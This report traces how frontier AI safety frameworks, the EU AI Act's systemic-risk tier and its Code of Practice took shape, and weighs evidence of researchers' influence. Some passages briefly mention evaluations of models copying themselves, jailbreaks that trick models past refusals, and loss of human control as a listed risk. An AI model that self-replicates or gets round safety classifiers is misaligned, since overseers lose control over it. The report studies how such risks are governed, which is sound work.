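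Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, was also sceptical. In *Figuring on Biggering*, he argued that proposals for capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI's risks. A more favourable commentary, *On the UK Summit*, called the push for company policies an area of "strong substance", because outsiders could now compare the companies' answers and press for better ones. The two reviews published that week did this, although Gray found that there was often little to compare. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, which is little help in judging either company's safety.

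### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The White House list had been mostly American companies, but this group also included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China.

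Each company promised to publish a framework, if it had not already, before a further summit in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's press release, the framework would set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and how the company would stay below that threshold. If the company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

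This added the duty to hold back that the White House commitments lacked, and turned the practices on the 2023 menu into a promise with a deadline. But the promise was voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds, taking advice from governments and others "as appropriate". A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years without breaking the promise.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16 signatories, so ten of the 16 had published one. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Naver's and Cohere's frameworks had no capability thresholds, so only eight of the 16 had published frameworks that included them.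 The Seoul promise was about risk thresholds, so a company could in principle keep it without a capability threshold, but it would need some other way to tell when a risk had become intolerable.

### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to assess how much each one committed its company to doing. They published a quotation or reason for every score. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

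They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance. Companies can copy arrangements such as internal audit from other industries, but seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Thresholds are part of risk analysis and evaluation, where the combined best score was only 39%. A company could not score higher than that by copying its competitors, which suggests that good thresholds are hard to write as well as inconvenient.

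The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. The study came from SaferAI, and Siméon Campos, an early critic of these policies, co-wrote it. Its criteria come from a framework that he and others had based on methods used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that thinks those methods don't suit AI would give its score little weight. The study also measured what companies had written, so a careful company with a brief document would score worse than a company that ignored its own detailed one.

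The detailed findings are harder to dismiss because many concern the promise the companies made in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several frameworks used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. A company that promises to stop when a risk becomes unacceptable, but never defines "unacceptable", has not fulfilled its Seoul commitment.

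Some companies also judged their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models, an approach Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out for misuse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), who looked at companies' practices as well as their documents, likewise found a lack of measurable thresholds and independent oversight. They thought Chinese companies had stronger basic accountability on some indicators, such as incident reporting, which Chinese law required.

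## Where did the EU's systemic-risk tier come from?

The companies' promises in Seoul were voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". EU officials based much of this tier's design on EU laws on online platforms, and researchers gave them the idea of measuring training compute. The Act did not require developers to set capability thresholds in advance. A Code of Practice added this step in 2025, and its drafters included several people who had worked on if-then commitments.

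### What the Act requires

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives large generative models as the typical example. A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

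The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the model's size, training data, computation, benchmark performance and number of users. A developer can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk.

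"High-impact" therefore describes how a model compares with its competitors, not how dangerous it is. If every model were harmless, the most capable ones would still meet the definition. And a model that could help someone build a weapon might stop meeting it once better models appeared, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

The compute threshold has a similar problem. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A developer that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations today could match that model with 10²⁵ operations in a year, and with about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The later model would fall outside the presumption. Recital 111 of the AI Act allows for this by calling for an initial threshold that is adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

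Developers of models in the tier have four extra duties under Article 55:

- Evaluate the model, including by red-teaming.
- Assess and reduce possible systemic risks in the EU.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released earlier into compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* is still 10²⁵.

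The Act covers testing for severe harms, but contains only part of an if-then commitment. Its threshold triggers a duty to manage risk, whatever the tests find. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but the Act does not specify which capability would lead to such an order.

### From uses to models

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of applications. As Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the draft barely covered companies that supplied models for other people's products. They only had to "cooperate, as appropriate" with whoever built the final system.

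National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, began to address general-purpose AI later that year. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed explicitly excluding it. In 2022, France instead proposed applying some of the high-risk rules to it. The Council adopted a version of the French approach on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's version let developers avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses.

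The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for every "foundation model", another name for a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that these duties would apply regardless of risk. Neither institution had yet proposed a special tier for the most capable models.

The Commission suggested the tier orally when the three institutions met on 2 and 3 October 2023. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) cites a press report in which one source said the threshold was not yet clear and another said "size could be a criterion". Within days the negotiators had provisionally backed the plan, according to Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023). They wanted to deal with models like GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

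Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, put the plan in writing on 17 October, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It circulated draft articles in a second Council note under the same title on 28 November. The plan changed considerably on the way to the final Act:

| | October note | November draft | Final Act |
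|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the tier | Very capable foundation models | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The same |
| Compute threshold | Roughly what the best models of 2024–25 would need | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Role of user numbers | A separate category for systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | 10,000 business users normally enough to put a model in the tier | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
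| Evaluating the model | Required for all foundation models, with outside red-teaming for the top tier | Required for all general-purpose models | Required only in the systemic-risk tier |

Kutterer reports that the negotiators discussed compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations. The last-minute cut from November's 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ put GPT-4 above the threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. BNN Bloomberg's *Here's How the EU Will Regulate Advanced AI Models Like ChatGPT* cited experts who thought GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify at the time. Negotiators may have lowered the threshold to include it, but this is a guess based on the cut's effect.

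By then France, Germany and Italy had tried to stop the Act from regulating the models themselves. They wanted the rules to apply to AI systems and their uses, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports. Under their proposal, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish information about their models. The proposal initially included no penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, links this position to two companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

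Google (2023) made a different objection in a paper for the negotiators, arguing that any extra tier should depend on tests of what models can do, not on compute, user numbers or training data. This proposal was closer to a capability threshold than anything in the Council's drafts, but Google wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to choose the tests. Its point about compute was reasonable, but a law needed some way to identify the models it covered, and nobody had agreed on the tests.

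The institutions reached a deal on 8 December. It included binding duties, which the three governments had opposed, but lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The October note had already included a code, so this was not simply a concession to the governments.

### Platforms and banks

The best-documented source for the tier is the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. It sets basic rules for all online platforms and stricter ones for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These larger platforms have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as effects on elections. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a very similar duty.

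The Council notes confirm the connection. The October note proposed a register of approved outside red-teamers, "building on the model" of a scheme in the Digital Services Act for people who report illegal content. The November draft went further and treated compliance with that law as a substitute for some duties under the AI Act. If a very large platform had built a model into its service, the model's developer would normally be presumed to have met the corresponding duties.

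Officials almost certainly also borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, a companion law that restrains dominant "gatekeeper" companies. Its thresholds include 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, the same figures as in the October note. It also lets a company that meets the thresholds argue that it should not count as a gatekeeper. Kutterer identifies this as the parallel for the AI Act's right to contest a classification, since platforms have to go to court to contest theirs under the Digital Services Act.

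Financial regulation is a more distant source. In banking, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the whole system, as when a bank's collapse causes its lenders to fail. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes an EU definition that covers disruptions of the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences" for the wider economy. The November draft of the AI Act similarly referred to "serious negative impact" on products, capital, services and society. The draft may have borrowed this wording from financial regulation, or both may use standard EU legal language.

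A bank regulator would look at who depends on whom, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The final definition comes closer to the financial idea where it refers to harm that can spread "across the value chain". For example, if 5,000 products rely on one model, a flaw in the model could affect all of them at once. But Carey argues that the Act stretches the concept well beyond such failures, to harms that arise from a model's interaction with society. In his view, "systemic risk" is mainly a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do.

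The Digital Services Act had already brought the term "systemic risk" into technology law, without defining it. The AI Act's negotiators probably took it from there, so finance influenced them mostly indirectly.

### Researchers and campaigners

Platform law had no way to recognise a very capable model before anyone was using it. Spain's October note said that tools for measuring such capabilities did not yet exist, and that "researchers have identified proxies" such as training compute. It described the proxy as coming from very recent research on language models. This is good evidence that the compute threshold came from researchers, but the note doesn't name any of them.

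Kutterer credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The footnote is weak support, because it cites a study of how training compute had grown, not a proposal to regulate it. Kutterer also points to *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, which gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible cut-off. Anderljung, the lead author, worked at the centre. The November draft used the same number, but Spanish officials could have copied it from the executive order that President Biden had signed four weeks earlier.

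Academic work on foundation models had a clearer influence on the vocabulary. Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021, and the Parliament put the term into its text two years later. Before the October talks, the Brussels think tank Bruegel published an essay, *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. It proposed stricter duties for "systemically important" foundation models, compared this with the Digital Services Act, and suggested computing resources as one way to identify such models. It cited Stanford researchers and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, as sources for such criteria, and acknowledged extensive feedback from Zenner.

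The essay contains most of the elements of the final tier, and its author was in contact with someone close to the negotiations. It mainly raised concerns about disinformation, bias, copyright, jobs and the burden on small companies, and did not mention models that escape human control. So the negotiators could have got the combination of a systemic tier and a compute criterion from people who were not primarily worried about AI catastrophe. But there is no known evidence that the Commission, which first suggested the two tiers, had read the essay.

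The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a detailed plan for tiers, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, on 27 September 2023, less than a week before the Commission's suggestion. The close timing doesn't establish that the plan influenced the Commission, which is unlikely to have developed its position from scratch in that week, though it may have known of the group's earlier work. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to technology, noticed that the Commission's idea resembled its own paper from July. Several groups had reached a similar solution to the same problem, which was that the Parliament's rules treated a start-up's model much like OpenAI's.

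The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. In its recommendations for the final negotiations, it opposed letting companies police themselves and called for an EU AI Office to discuss planned releases with them (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The EU created an AI Office, but the Parliament had already proposed one in June 2023. The institute may well have helped keep general-purpose models in the Act, but there is much less evidence that it influenced the tier's design or threshold.

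### How European was the tier?

There is a strong case that the tier's structure, at least, originated independently in Europe and didn't require anyone to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. EU officials already had a template with tiers, numerical thresholds, a right to object and codes of practice. They had been arguing about general-purpose AI since 2021, well before any company had a frontier safety framework. They also had an ordinary political reason to single out the largest models, because it let them regulate OpenAI and Google while sparing smaller European companies.

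The case against an origin in platform law rests on the tier's criteria, since a straightforward copy would have counted users. The October note did count them, but in a separate category, and the November draft made the number of business users one of two automatic routes into the tier. In the final Act, user numbers are only a factor in the Commission's decisions. Over about seven weeks, the negotiators moved away from the platform model and towards a concern with capabilities that nobody yet fully understood. The final text even has a recital that mentions self-replicating models, a concern unlikely to have come from platform law.

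The EU could probably have created a tier for big models on its own, and the available documents support a European origin for most of the tier's legal mechanisms. The focus on capability came more from AI researchers, only some of whom were safety researchers. This account covers only the Act, which still left developers to decide when a risk was too high.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission had the Code of Practice drafted to fill in such details, and published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

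For each of these, a developer has to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if that risk is acceptable, with a margin for error.

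For example, a company might set one tier at a model that helps trained biologists work faster, and another at a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If its current model is in the lower tier, the company must already have written down which protections the higher tier would require. It must also estimate when it will reach the higher tier. If a later model reaches that tier and the protections are inadequate, the company has to add better ones or hold the model back. Together, these requirements have all five components of an if-then commitment.

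The drafters were independent experts whom the Commission appointed in September 2024. Three of their four working groups dealt with systemic risk:

| Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Companies' internal governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

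Bengio was a lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced the phrase "if-then commitments". Anderljung had co-written both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the 2024 paper on risk thresholds. Rajkumar had worked on frontier AI in the UK's technology department. Schaake, by contrast, was a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the consultation, but the experts drafted the text.

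The Code's drafters also had company frameworks to work from, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before drafting began. The Code does not present its tiers as an adaptation of any one company's policy, so the frameworks' influence has to be inferred from its contents. Like the Code, all three frameworks define tiers by capability. The Code's rule about a tier not yet reached is most like Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each safety level before training a model at the level below it. The link is more specific on security, where the March 2025 draft used a level from RAND's scale for protecting model weights, and Anthropic had based its own security commitments on RAND's work.

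The Code's thresholds are therefore much less likely than the Act's tier to have originated independently in Europe. The EU supplied the legal instrument, having used codes for years for subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The drafters filled it with practices that AI companies and safety researchers had already developed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories choose their own tiers and their own definition of acceptable risk, so a company could set them too high, as it could under the Seoul commitments. But it now has to justify its choices to a regulator that can demand more information, order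 changes and impose fines.

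## What do dates, shared authors and copied wording prove?

The evidence that AI safety researchers influenced the EU's Code of Practice is that their proposals came earlier, some of the researchers helped draft the Code, and its contents resemble their proposals. The evidence for the UK and the White House is similar. All of it is indirect, and some is much stronger than the rest.

### How to test a claim of influence

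Political scientists and historians often use process tracing, a method of examining evidence from within a single case to work out what caused an outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies evidence-based tests of a claim by whether the claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

Failing a "hoop test" rules a claim out, but passing only keeps it possible. For example, a claim that one document influenced another fails if the first document's ideas didn't reach the second's writers before they finished. Passing a "smoking-gun test" nearly confirms a claim, but failing weakens it only slightly, because most murderers are not found holding the gun. Collier also describes weak clues, or "straws in the wind", and rare tests that confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others.

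His running example is a Sherlock Holmes story about a murdered racehorse trainer. One suspect owned a possible weapon, so he passes a hoop test, but so would anyone else who owned a heavy stick. The drugged supper that put a stable boy to sleep came from the trainer's household, which is close to a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began there.

Some invented numbers show the difference, with Bayes' rule giving the effect on the odds:

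| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Effect of passing on the odds | Effect of failing on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | Roughly doubles them | Divides them by 50 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | Multiplies them by 30 | Reduces them by about 30% |

The claim that Anthropic took its basic rule from ARC passes both kinds of test. ARC's job advertisement came first, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework. That credit is strong evidence because companies can thank an adviser without crediting them with the idea. Collier warns, however, that the strength of a clue depends on what the investigator already assumes, and someone could still dismiss the acknowledgement as politeness.

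### Who was first?

The main proposals, company practices and government texts give these dates for the five components of an if-then commitment:

| Component | Early proposal | Early company example | US or UK government text | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 2014, Bostrom | By March 2023, OpenAI | July 2023, White House commitments | June 2024, AI Act |
| Testing for catastrophic harms | 2014, Bostrom | By March 2023, OpenAI | July 2023, White House commitments | June 2024, AI Act |
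| A threshold fixed in advance | 2014, Bostrom | September 2023, Anthropic | October 2023, UK list of practices | July 2025, Code of Practice |
| A safeguard promised in advance | September 2022, ARC | September 2023, Anthropic | October 2023, UK list of practices | July 2025, Code of Practice |
| A duty to hold back | 2014, Bostrom | September 2023, Anthropic | October 2023, UK list of practices | July 2025, Code of Practice |

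Bostrom has four of the five earliest dates only because the table accepts rough versions. If a threshold has to specify a task that a tester could set, the earliest date for thresholds moves to 2023, when Barnes and then Anthropic described thresholds of this kind. Testing before release is much older than AI if ordinary product testing counts.

Dates are most useful for ruling things out. The paper that introduced the phrase "if-then commitments" appeared a month after Anthropic's policy, so the published paper can't have been the policy's source. But people often pass ideas on before they publish them. For example, someone going only by publication dates would conclude that Anthropic got the idea of capability scaling from Donelan, the UK technology secretary, but she probably got it from the researchers.

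*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also circulated before its publication in May 2023. In their acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues mention an online discussion of the topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, both held that February. People at those events could have used the ideas three months before the paper was published.

Laws are harder to date because they take so long to make. Negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, before companies made their Seoul commitments in May 2024. But the Act is dated 13 June 2024 and came into force on 1 August, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, so going by the official dates alone, Seoul could have influenced it.

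Even a correct date does not show that later writers knew of the earlier work or needed it. Bostrom's book came out nine years before Anthropic's policy, but US nuclear licences with limits and required actions predate both.

### Twenty-one authors

Shared authors are better evidence of contact than dates. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" has 21 authors: ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and eight from ARC, universities and research institutes. Those three companies published the earliest frontier safety frameworks, and staff at each had already argued in print that sufficiently worrying test results should delay training.

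The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes "self-proliferation", which ARC Evals had already tested for in GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano, ARC's founder, co-wrote the paper, and Barnes, who led the tests, commented on it, so ARC almost certainly influenced that part of the list.

The acknowledgements also thank Alaga, Schuett and Koessler, who later wrote about coordinated pausing and risk thresholds. When their papers agree with this one, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people with no connection to it.

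At least five of the authors later worked for or advised governments. Anderljung helped draft the EU's Code. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce on secondment, according to its *first progress report* (2023). The other three, Jade Leung, Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, had more prominent roles.

Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to its profile *Jade Leung*. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), and was one of three organisers of the February workshop. She then had a "leading role" in setting up what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was already the institute's chief technology officer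 when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both posts at the end of the month and become the institute's vice-chair.

Christiano joined the UK Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

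Bengio was on the same UK advisory board. In November 2023 the UK government (2023) commissioned him to chair an international report on the science of AI risk, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists him as chair of the EU working group on technical safeguards.

These careers show that the researchers had access to governments, but several of the jobs began too late to explain the policies that people might attribute to them:

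| Post | Start | Too late to explain | In time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Bengio, UK Taskforce advisory board | By 7 September 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | UK list of practices, October 2023 |
| Bengio, chair of the international report | November 2023 | UK list of practices, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| Christiano, US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
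| Bengio, EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | AI Act, June 2024 | The finished Code, July 2025 |
| Leung, prime minister's AI adviser | August 2025 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Later UK policy |

The researchers may also have influenced a policy through a private conversation or a published paper before they had an official job. Leung's case is also uncertain because Tech.eu gives only the year she left OpenAI, which doesn't establish whether she was working for the UK government by October 2023.

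A more serious problem with this kind of evidence is that people write papers together partly because they already agree, and governments hire people partly for their views. Suppose a minister in 2023 had decided to take catastrophic risks seriously and wanted an expert. There were few to choose from, so the minister would probably have hired someone who had worked with this group, but the policy might have been much the same whoever got the job.

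Nobody seems to have checked whether five government advisers out of 21 authors is a high number compared with similar papers by people with other views. Five of 21 equally prominent authors of a paper on bias in AI might also have become government advisers. Knowing how a policy changed after a particular person arrived would be more informative, but that would require seeing the drafts.

### The clause about models that copy themselves

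Matching wording can be strong evidence that one text borrowed from another, because two people who reach the same idea independently rarely express it in the same words. Shared mistakes are especially useful. Scholars use them to work out which old manuscript was copied from which, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error by chance.

Under the July 2023 commitments, in the version the White House published, companies were to pay attention to whether models could copy themselves. That October, the G7, a group of large democracies, covered the same subject in a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. G7 leaders welcomed the code on 30 October (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The subject then appeared in the AI Act, in a recital (European Commission,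 *Recital 110*). Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and impose no duties of their own.

| Text | Clause on copying | List of ways to help with weapons | Clause on a "chain reaction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | No |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Yes |
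| Recital 110, June 2024 | The same as the G7 code | The same as the G7 code | Yes |

The White House reused its original wording on models copying themselves in September 2023, when more companies signed. The G7 code clearly draws on the American text. Their items on cyberattacks share 27 consecutive words, including a reminder that these abilities can also be useful for defence. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a scholarly article, also describes the code as building on G7 members' existing policies.

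Recital 110 follows the G7 code rather than the White House directly. It includes the code's addition about "training other models" and lacks the same comma between "design" and "acquisition", so two activities read as one that makes no sense. The two texts also share an identical 31-word clause, which warns of an event that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Domain activity" is not a normal English phrase, and two committees are unlikely to have come up with it separately.

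If a drafter working independently had a one-in-50 chance of leaving out that comma, and a drafter copying the G7 text was almost certain to leave it out, the missing comma alone would multiply the odds of copying by about 50. The mention of biological weapons in both texts would be much weaker evidence, because almost any list of extreme risks from AI would include them.

The recital attributes its list of risks to "international approaches", which also suggests that the wording went from the G7 to the EU. But the EU takes part in G7 meetings, so its officials may have contributed some of the phrases to the code.

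We can't trace the wording back further than July 2023. The White House text cites no research, and its phrase "make copies of themselves" matches neither Shevlane and colleagues' "self-proliferation" nor ARC's "autonomous replication". Research could still have influenced the text, because officials usually rewrite technical terms for a general audience. The evidence for a link between researchers and the White House is good but not conclusive. Self-copying was an unusual subject in 2023, and two of the companies had let ARC test for it.

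The White House clause left out most of what ARC had tested, and the later versions were vaguer. The G7 and EU versions refer to models "training other models", which happens routinely when developers use a large model to train a smaller one. No version includes a threshold or a safeguard, so tracing the wording shows how a subject for testing reached EU law, but not how if-then commitments did.

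### Have citation studies settled it?

No published citation or network study seems to have tested whether AI safety research influenced capability thresholds or if-then commitments. The most closely related studies address other questions.

*MAIR* (2021) looked for links between research and policy in explainable AI, the study of how to make AI decisions understandable. It started with 742 papers and found 16 that policy documents had cited. The 23 citations came from seven documents by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the British innovation foundation NESTA. The same method could be applied to frontier safety frameworks, but it would probably find few citations there too.

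Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications in the field and found that research had grown significantly since 2015, but with a "severe lack" of research into concrete policies. So officials who wanted a detailed proposal at that time would have had few papers to cite, but the researchers did not examine whether officials read any of them.

Another approach is to compare the policy documents themselves. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five language models score the similarity of ten public documents, activity by activity. The scores varied substantially between models. Three human experts who checked two pairs of documents mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs. Even reliable scores wouldn't show that one document influenced another, because two documents can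 be similar when neither writer has seen the other's work.

Counting citations would probably underestimate researchers' influence on governments, because officials rarely cite their sources. The White House commitments cite no papers, and Spain's note on the AI Act credits only "researchers" for the idea of using compute. Companies' citations could instead overstate researchers' influence. OpenAI acknowledged the influence of METR's proposal in a document from May 2026, more than two years after its first framework. The acknowledgement may well be accurate, but a company can add one later because the source has become respected or because regulators now expect it.

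Better evidence may exist in private. Nina Tannenwald's study of why the US did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945, one of Collier's examples, drew on official documents, memoirs and biographies. Most of the equivalent material for the AI policies of 2023 is not yet public. People can start requesting records from Biden's White House under US law in January 2030, though some confidential advice may stay closed for up to 12 years after he left office.

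## Did thresholds work as their designers expected?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks and the EU had a Code of Practice with capability tiers. But a threshold makes AI safer only if, at some point, a company acts differently because of it. Anthropic's policy is the best test case, because one of its thresholds has led to new safeguards and people who worked on the policy have explained what they think went wrong.

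### The first crossing

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January to work mainly on the policy, says it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the risk was high.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. They are meant to withstand jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its refusal training. Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic had to run them cheaply in its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the other companies that sell access to Claude to use them. These jobs fell to different departments,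 most of which had other priorities.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without the policy or something very much like it. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, and having a publicly declared goal helped persuade busy colleagues to cooperate. Karnofsky helped devise such policies, so he has a stake in their success. But he made the claim while arguing that the policy had serious flaws, and he was unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort. The claim is also plausible because a company would not normally prioritize a filter that annoys paying customers.

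The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its network. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can send out 10 gigabits a second needs about 13 minutes to copy them. At 10 megabits a second, the theft takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many smaller and duller improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protection against a skilled employee with authorised access, so the promised safeguard, like the threshold, was vague.

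Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later proposed changing how the classifiers worked, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report.

### Neither low nor high

More than nine months after switching on the safeguards, Anthropic still could not show that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were too weak to be dangerous. But passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

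A hypothetical trial shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. Forty novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and eight succeed, while another 40 attempt it without the model and four succeed. The success rate is 20% with the model and 10% without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The result is consistent both with the model giving no help and with it more than tripling a novice's chance of success. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many novices, and the larger trial would still test an old model on a harmless task.

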